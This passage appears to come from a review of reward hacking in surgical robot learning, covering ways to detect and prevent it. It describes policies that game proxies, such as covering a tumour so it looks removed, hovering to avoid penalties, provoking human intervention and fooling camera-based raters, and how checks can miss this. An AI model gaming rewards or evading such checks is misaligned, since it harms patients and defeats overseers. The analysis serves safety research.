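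These figures may be optimistic, because Shihab and colleagues chose the detection thresholds using the same labelled episodes. Their detector for specification gaming compares the proxy with the true objective, so it needs information that is missing in an operation. In the walking tasks, the true objective was energy efficiency, which is much easier to measure than the condition of a patient's tissue.

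Their other detectors look for sudden jumps in reward, unusual sequences of actions, and scores far outside the normal range. These might have caught the aircraft controllers, whose scores were nearly perfect, but would probably miss a gripper that makes ordinary movements above the fat and earns a steady reward of zero. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey mainly about language models, similarly warns that monitoring known symptoms one by one can miss new exploits.

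### Watching the right recordings

After training, somebody should watch recordings of the robot's attempts. Suppose 10 of 500 simulated attempts involve gaming. A person who watches 20 attempts at random has about a two in three chance of missing all 10. But if gaming earns the highest reward, as covering the tumour does, sorting the recordings by reward puts those 10 first.

Designers who watch only the best runs can miss other failures. In the retraction example with a force penalty λ of 0.02, a successful run earns 0.6, a failed one −0.4, and a hovering one 0. If a policy hovers only some of the time, the hovering runs rank between the successes and the failures, so designers also need to watch a random sample.

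Anyone checking a policy on video should use a different camera angle from the one used to assign its reward. A second view would probably have shown OpenAI's raters that the robot hand wasn't holding the object.

When a viewer notices odd behaviour in a run, Knox and colleagues suggest estimating the run's return and comparing it with the return of the same run, changed just enough to remove the behaviour. If the odd version earns more, the reward probably has a loophole. In the tumour example, lifting the flap of fat away at the end reduces the reward from 1.00 to 0. If lifting the flap away had made no difference, the behaviour would more likely have been an ordinary mistake.

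### Adding a sensor and testing on hardware

Designers can check for gaming with an independent sensor whose readings the reward never uses, such as the scales in the irrigation study. In tumour removal, researchers could weigh the tissue the robot cuts out or use ultrasound to look beneath the fat.

Checking a policy with a second sensor helps little if the same event can fool both sensors. Suppose each of two cameras misses remaining tumour in 10 per cent of runs. If their errors are unrelated, both miss it in 1 per cent of runs. But if every miss happens because a flap of fat hides the tumour from both cameras, both miss it in 10 per cent. Designers must also leave the second sensor's readings out of the reward, because otherwise the policy can learn to exploit that sensor's weaknesses too.

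Shahid and colleagues list several measures that could serve as independent checks, including peak force, crossings of anatomical boundaries, and GEARS, a scale experts use to rate robotic surgical skill. Experts often give these ratings from video, so they can miss what the camera doesn't show.

A hardware test can expose a policy whose score depends on a simulator fault, such as one that lets a grasp work with the jaws closed. But a lower success rate on the real robot doesn't prove gaming. Shahid and colleagues report that success at moving a point inside tissue fell from about 100 per cent in simulation to about 73 per cent on a real robot, a drop that ordinary differences between simulated and real tissue could explain. The simulated success rate is missing for several of the studies they list as comparing simulated and real performance, so readers can't calculate a drop.

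Hardware tests also miss loopholes that work in the real world. Luo and colleagues' policies still opened the wrong drawer when run on a real arm, and a flap of fat would also hide a tumour in real surgery.

### The covered tumour and the hovering gripper

The table applies these checks to two constructed examples from earlier sections.

| Check | Covered tumour | Robot that avoids contact |
|---|---|---|
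| Scripted policies | Expose it if someone scripts the covering, which scores 1.00 against 0.90 for a good removal | Expose a misspecified reward (at λ = 0.06, hovering earns 0 and a skilled attempt −0.3) but miss a learning trap (at λ = 0.02, a skilled attempt earns 0.5) |
| Reward plotted against privileged state | Exposes it: the reward reaches 1.00 but no tumour has gone | Exposes it: at λ = 0.02, a beginner's average reward rises from −0.3 to 0 as its success falls from 10 per cent to 0 |
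| Highest-scoring recordings | Expose it, unless the viewer sees only the final image | Miss occasional hovering, which scores less than success |
| Random recordings | Expose it if it happens often | Expose it if it happens often |
| Force sensor | Probably misses it, since moving loose fat takes little force | Reads zero, which is a warning only if the viewer knows that the task requires contact |
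| Second camera | Misses it if the fat blocks both views | Exposes it: the tissue hasn't moved |
| Hardware test | Exposes it only if someone looks under the fat | Exposes it to an onlooker, but a log of forces and collisions looks perfect |

The comparison with privileged state exposes both failures even if no one predicted them, but it requires a suitable outcome measure. Plotting reward against collisions, for example, would make the hovering robot look excellent.

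### Replacing privileged state on a patient

During an operation, nobody can read the exact volume of tumour or the condition of every piece of tissue from a computer, so a team would have to combine several partial measurements.

During the operation, ultrasound can show tissue beneath the surface, and a surgeon can lift the fat to look underneath. Scans taken beforehand show where the tumour was, but they become less accurate as the robot moves the tissue. Force sensors can warn of hard pulling but can't show whether the robot has exposed the right structure.

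Some of the best evidence arrives after the operation. A pathologist can check whether tumour cells reach the edge of the removed tissue, and a later scan can show whether any tumour remains. These results come too late to stop the robot, but over many operations they could show whether high rewards correspond to good outcomes. Shahid and colleagues criticise the field for evaluating robots on proxy measures rather than patient outcomes.

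Designers shouldn't rely mainly on operations on patients to find rare failures. If a policy games its reward in 2 per cent of operations, a team would need about 150 operations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it happen at least once. It would be much safer to look for these failures beforehand on artificial organs with built-in sensors, or on animal specimens that researchers can dissect afterwards. These are suggestions rather than tested methods.

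### Why surgical studies may understate the problem

Few surgical papers report gaming, possibly because researchers usually fix a bad reward before they publish. This explanation is an inference, and nobody seems to have surveyed surgical robotics groups about it.

The closest evidence comes from research on self-driving cars. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the published work, and suggest that trial and error would probably have removed them. Surgical researchers at least sometimes work in a similar way, as Scheikl and colleagues did with their gallbladder reward.

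A loophole repaired this way may return. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, confirmed in experiments that designers can fit a reward too closely to one learning algorithm and its settings. Another group that uses the published reward with a different algorithm could therefore run into problems the original group never saw. Knox and colleagues also suspect that designers train longer with the final reward than they did while adjusting it, which would give the policy more time to find a loophole.

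Shahid and colleagues' review can't establish how common reward hacking is. It describes the problem as common with hand-tuned rewards but gives no count. It also excluded papers of four pages or fewer and preprints with fewer than 50 citations, which could easily have removed brief reports of rewards that failed. The reviewers acknowledge that they didn't assess publication bias, the tendency for successful results to be published more often than failures.

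Designers can also miss gaming if they do too few training runs. Each run starts from a random seed, a number that determines its chance events, and different seeds can produce different policies. If one run in five leads to gaming, a group that trains only once has an 80 per cent chance of missing it. That chance falls to 33 per cent with five runs and 11 per cent with ten.

Shahid and colleagues call for a standard set of surgical tests that includes reporting random seeds. Researchers would also need to report the result of every run. If they train several policies and publish only the one with the highest reward, they may pick one that games the reward. They may also discard such a policy without mentioning it if they choose by how good the videos look.

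## What constraints, verification and human judgements prevent

Checks like those above help a designer notice gaming. Other methods try to prevent it during training by limiting what the robot may do, proving that it stays within those limits, or drawing on human judgement. Limits on force, contact and position can stop harmful shortcuts, but a robot can satisfy all of them by staying still. Preventing this requires some information about what the robot should achieve.

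### A limit in place of a penalty

In constrained reinforcement learning, training maximises reward while keeping a separately measured cost below a limit:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R(π) is the policy's expected return, J_C(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the limit. With a fixed penalty, training instead maximises J_R(π) − λJ_C(π), and the designer has to choose the weight λ.

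In a constructed version of the retraction task, success earns a reward of 1 and the cost is force multiplied by time, in newton-steps. The robot can hover, pull gently or pull roughly.

| Policy | Chance of success | Cost | Return at λ = 0.001 | Return at λ = 0.02 | Return at λ = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pull gently | 0.90 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| Pull roughly | 0.95 | 60 | 0.89 | −0.25 | −2.65 |

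Pulling gently is the best policy only if the weight λ is between 0.00125 and 0.045. With a limit of 20 newton-steps instead, it is the best policy and no weight is needed. The designer still has to choose the limit, but it is easier to ask a surgeon whether a given force is reasonable than to ask about an abstract weight. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that constrained methods only move the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints.

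The limit in this formula applies to an average. If the designer raises it to 25, the best policy makes a rough pull in one of every eight attempts, because 7/8 × 20 + 1/8 × 60 = 25. To rule out every rough pull, the designer needs a limit on each attempt or each step.

Suppose the reward also subtracts 0.01 for each step of movement, and a gentle retraction takes 100 steps. Pulling gently then returns 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, while hovering incurs no penalty and returns 0. Hovering is the best policy, and a stricter force limit wouldn't change that. The designer has to increase the reward for success or add a requirement that hovering doesn't meet, such as an average exposure of at least 80 per cent. A policy could still game that requirement if the measure of exposure is faulty.

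A common way to train under a constraint is to let the program adjust the penalty weight itself:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (J_C − d))

The constant η sets the size of each adjustment. The weight rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it. But if the limit is zero, the cost can never be below it, so the weight can never fall. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (Zhang, Handwerker and Varga, 2026) warns that the weight may then grow so large that training becomes unstable. A very large weight also acts like a harsh contact penalty, which can teach a beginner to stay away from the tissue.

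### Safe in front of an obstacle

Zhang and colleagues tried a method that needs no such weight. In their simulation, a person and a robot jointly push a surgical instrument around a rigid obstacle to a goal. Training reduces whichever of these two quantities is larger:

max(predicted violation, task cost − z)

Here z is an adjustable ceiling on the task cost. If the policy is heading for a collision, the safety violation is the larger term, and training reduces it. Otherwise, training reduces the task cost.

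The researchers compared this constrained method, called the epigraph method, with MADDPG and rMAPPO, two algorithms that used ordinary penalties. All the policies learned to avoid a sphere, and the researchers then tested them on a cube in a different position.

| Training method | Progress towards the goal | Share of steps in collision |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG, with penalties | 59.6% | 0% |
| rMAPPO, with penalties | 95.6% | 1.1% |
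| Epigraph method, with a constraint | 93.4% | 0% |

The MADDPG policies waited a long time in front of the cube, while the constrained policies went around it. Judged only by collisions, the two were equally safe. With a more complicated obstacle, two of three MADDPG runs stopped 248 to 267 mm from the goal, again without a collision. MADDPG also stayed closest to the planned line on average, because those two runs never made the detour.

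This probably isn't specification gaming. In the cube test, the MADDPG policies scored less than half as much as rMAPPO, so the full reward reflected the failure, although the collision record didn't. The constrained policies kept moving because their task reward increased when they made progress or reached the goal, neither of which was part of the safety constraint.

### Eleven verified limits on tissue retraction

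Pore and colleagues combined a safety penalty with mathematical verification in their study of the kidney task. They rejected constrained reinforcement learning because they expected it to restrict exploration and weaken performance. Instead, they subtracted 1 from the usual reward at each step when the arm touched an organ or the gripper left a defined workspace. The workspace kept the instrument away from hard structures such as the ribs and spine. They ignored collisions with soft tissue near the tumour.

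The paper's formula for this reward in steps before the grasp appears to contain a sign error. The printed version, −(k × distance − 0.5) − c, gives values from 0 to 0.5 when there is no collision, but the text states the usual range of −1 to −0.5. The printed formula would reward the gripper for waiting beside the tumour without grasping, because a grasp would reduce the reward to zero or less.

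After training, the researchers analysed the policy's neural network without running the robot. They wrote 11 properties, each covering one edge of the workspace during either the approach or the lift. Each property requires that, for a given range of inputs, the network's top-ranked move is never the one that would take the gripper over that edge.

The verification program calculates the highest and lowest values that each of the network's outputs could take over the input range. If these bounds overlap too much to show whether the property holds, the program splits the range into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation on each. The violation rate is the share of the input range in which the property fails.

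The policy trained with the penalty had an average violation rate of 3.07 per cent, compared with 27.02 per cent for the one trained without it. It satisfied nine of the 11 properties completely. Most of its violations were on the side near the spine, where it failed in 24.4 per cent of the range and the policy trained without the penalty failed in 91.4 per cent.

Pore and colleagues call the violation rate an upper bound on the probability of a violation. This would hold if the robot spent equal time in every part of the range, but it could spend most of its time in the unsafe 3 per cent. They therefore also ran 1,000 simulated episodes and found that the policy rarely entered the states where it would violate a property.

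A policy that received penalties for only three of the limits violated a different limit throughout that limit's range, while the policy trained with no penalties violated it in only 30 per cent of the range. Pore and colleagues suggest that avoiding some edges may have pushed the policy towards others, but say that this needs more investigation.

None of the 11 properties concerns exposing the tumour. Average exposure was 41 per cent with the penalty and 42 per cent without it, so the penalty made the robot much safer but no better at retraction. Grasps near the attached edge of the fat still left the tumour covered, as in the group's other kidney studies.

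The network's inputs describe the gripper and its targets but not the shape of the fat, so adding a twelfth property of the same kind wouldn't have let the researchers verify that the tumour was visible. A network that always chose to stay still would have satisfied all 11 properties.

### Correcting unsafe actions during the task

A safety filter leaves the trained policy unchanged and corrects its actions as it works. Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, built one for the da Vinci robot using a control barrier function. This function, b, measures the safety margin around a forbidden zone. At each moment, the filter chooses the action closest to the policy's own choice that satisfies

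db/dt ≥ −γb

where db/dt is how fast the margin changes. For a simple illustration, let b be the distance to the zone and γ be 0.5 per second. At 10 mm from the zone, the instrument may approach at up to 5 mm per second, and at 2 mm, only 1 mm per second. If the instrument stays still outside a fixed zone, db/dt is zero and the condition always holds.

Hu and colleagues tested the filter on several simulated tasks, with 60 attempts per condition. In one task, the robot had to pick up a needle with a forbidden cylinder in the way.

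| Policy | Collisions, without and with the filter | Success without a collision, without and with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with demonstrations | 98% → 0% | 0% → 87% |
| Imitation learning | 100% → 5% | 0% → 12% |

The filter worked very well with the policy trained by reinforcement learning. With the imitation policy, it prevented nearly all the collisions, but the robot completed the task without hitting the cylinder in only 12 per cent of attempts. In about 83 per cent, it neither hit the cylinder nor completed the task. The paper also lists a 99 per cent success rate for this filtered policy, but that figure measures the original policy and ignores collisions, so the 12 per cent is the better measure of the robot's usefulness.

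The mathematical guarantee holds only if errors in the filter's learned model of the robot stay within an estimated bound. In simulation, the filtered policies still collided in up to 18 per cent of attempts, depending on the task and policy. On a real da Vinci arm, the policy trained by reinforcement learning entered the forbidden zone in all 10 trials without the filter and in none with it.

*Learning-Based Adaptive Control for Surgical Robotic Exposure Task on Deformable Tissues* (2026) pairs a force limit with a stopping condition. The controller incurs no force penalty while the estimated force is below a safe threshold, and it keeps adjusting the tissue until the region of interest is fully exposed. A motionless grasper would satisfy the force limit but never expose the region. Both the limit and the stopping condition depend on accurate measurements, since a neural network estimates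 the force and a camera tracks the tissue.

Shahid and colleagues report that fewer than 3 per cent of applied studies used explicit safety constraints, formal verification or evaluation designed around regulatory requirements. One exception they describe is safe experience reshaping, which learns the boundary of safe behaviour from past attempts and moves an unsafe action back inside it before the robot acts. In tests on cutting and removing tissue, it reduced violations more than penalties did and maintained or improved task success.

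### A surgeon who can stop the robot

A person can also supervise the robot during training. Shahid and colleagues describe a system in which a surgeon could take over the controls and unsafe attempts ended early. They report substantially fewer violations while the policy was exploring, but give no figures.

A supervisor can recognise dangers that nobody wrote into the constraint. But a supervisor who steps in only when something looks dangerous will never interrupt a motionless robot. The instructions to the supervisor therefore need to cover inactivity too.

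The robot may also learn to exploit human intervention, depending on how the reward treats it. If the robot loses reward at each step and being stopped ends the attempt without further penalty, it may do something alarming to be stopped sooner, a problem Scheikl and colleagues suspected in LapGym. If the surgeon instead finishes the retraction and the robot still receives the reward for success, it may learn to wait for help. Designers can avoid this by recording who completed the task and giving the robot no credit for the surgeon's work.

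Credit is hard to assign when a person and a robot share control. Zhang and colleagues tested their policies with two human operators, who made 60 attempts in total. With the constrained policies, the operators reached the goal every time without a collision. But the operators supplied roughly 40 to 63 per cent of the pushing, depending on the policy, and the researchers didn't test them working alone, so the results don't show how much the robot helped.

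When one rMAPPO policy and the operator were both pushing, their forces opposed each other 99.7 per cent of the time. The pair still succeeded in seven of ten attempts, with few collisions. A limit on collisions can't prevent a robot from opposing the operator, because the two can push against each other without hitting anything.

### Learning a reward from rankings

People can also influence the reward itself by ranking attempts. A ranking can place a clumsy but useful retraction above an attempt in which the robot doesn't move, which a force limit cannot do.

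Karimi, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery*, used rankings to train a robot for electrocautery, in which a heated tool cuts tissue. Their system learned from imperfect demonstrations in four steps:

1. A depth camera recorded the scene as a point cloud, a set of points on the visible surfaces. A neural network called an encoder compressed it into 256 numbers.
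2. Another network received these numbers and the tool's position, and gave each moment of a demonstration a score.
3. Training adjusted the scores so that the better demonstration in each ranked pair had the higher total.
4. PPO trained a policy to maximise the learned score.

If J(A) and J(B) are the total scores of two demonstrations, the model's probability that B is better is

e^J(B) / (e^J(A) + e^J(B))

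In one simulated task, the robot had to touch two spheres in any order. In the other, it had to use the shape of a lifted sheet of tissue to find the hidden point where the sheet was attached. Policies trained on the learned reward succeeded in about 80 per cent of attempts at each task, compared with about 85 and almost 90 per cent for policies trained on the researchers' own exact reward. The simulator didn't model the cutting, so an attempt counted as a success if the robot reached the right points.

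Karimi and colleagues then tested the system on beef. For each trial, it generated 200 possible movements, and the robot carried out the one with the highest learned score. The robot reached the attachment point and cut the tissue in five of seven trials. In the other two, it stopped just short. They traced both failures to the encoder, which poorly represented point clouds unlike those in training. They suspect that real tissue looked too different from the simulated kind.

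The two failed movements had each scored highest out of 200, so they resemble gaming. But the highest-scoring movement could also fail if the policy misread an unfamiliar scene and all 200 movements were poor.

No people ranked the demonstrations in these experiments. The researchers ranked them with a formula that used the exact positions of the attachment points:

R = maximum of 1 / (distance² + ε)

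This formula may also have a loophole. Suppose it counts only the spheres that remain, measures distance in metres and sets ε at 0.0001, as in the sphere task. Hovering 1 cm from a sphere then earns 5,000 per step. Touching the sphere makes it disappear, and if the other sphere is 10 cm away, the reward drops to about 99. A ranking based on this formula could therefore favour hovering over finishing. The high success rates suggest that this rarely mattered, but a learned reward can reproduce such a fault in the rankings, whether a person or a formula produced them.

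Rankings can correct a reward with badly chosen weights or an incomplete list of measurements. If a surgeon consistently ranks slow, gentle retractions above fast, rough ones, the learned reward can reflect that preference without anyone choosing a weight for force. Rankings could also have corrected the kidney reward if a surgeon had ranked lifts that exposed the tumour above lifts that left it covered.

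Learning a reward from a surgeon's rankings works only if the surgeon can see whether the tumour was removed or just hidden. Someone who sees only the final camera image might rank a tumour covered with fat above one that is 90 per cent removed. The learned reward would then be higher for covering the tumour, just as OpenAI's system rewarded a hand that only appeared to hold an object. More rankings from the same image would reinforce the error.

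The encoder can also leave out information the surgeon has. Suppose a surgeon knows from a force sensor that one of two retractions tore tissue behind the kidney, but the point clouds and tool positions are identical. The reward network must then give both retractions the same total score, and the formula gives each a 50 per cent chance of being better, however often the surgeon ranks them. For the scores to differ, the designer would have to include the force reading in the network's input.

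### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer can also penalise a policy for straying from one that people already trust. Laidlaw and colleagues define both reward hacking and a reasonable proxy relative to a base policy. A reasonable proxy must correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Gaming becomes possible when training takes the robot into situations where this correlation no longer holds.

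They prove a lower limit on how much a new policy improves:

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r

Both gains are relative to the base policy and measured in standard deviations of its rewards. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how differently the two policies distribute their time among states and actions. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If χ² rises to 4, the lower limit falls to −0.25, so the new policy could be worse than the base policy.

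The method therefore maximises the proxy return minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Laidlaw and colleagues tested it in several simulations, with five training runs per setting. The table shows the median true return, where higher is better.

| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
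| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the insulin simulation, the true reward was the patient's health and the proxy emphasised the cost of treatment, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' choice. In all four simulations, training on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy, and adding the penalty did better. But the table uses the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward in each simulation. A surgical team would need a separate measure of success to choose the strength.

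This penalty can discourage inaction because the trusted base policy does the task. Suppose the base policy spends 1 per cent of its time motionless at one point above the fat, and a new policy spends all its time there. Then χ² is 1/0.01 − 1 = 99, a very large departure. Comparing only action probabilities at that point might miss the problem. If the base policy stays still half the time when it gets there, always staying still looks like a modest change.

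Staying close to a base policy won't remove mistakes that the policy already makes often, such as opening the wrong drawer. It may also keep the robot from finding a better technique. If the measured state omits the fat, a good grasp and a bad one can look equally close to the surgeon's behaviour.

Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test a surgical robot. The nearest surgical evidence is the earlier kidney experiment, in which rewarding expert-like movements greatly increased tumour exposure. That method used a different formula, but its demonstrations gave examples of where to grasp the fat so that the tumour came into view, which the 11 workspace limits did not.
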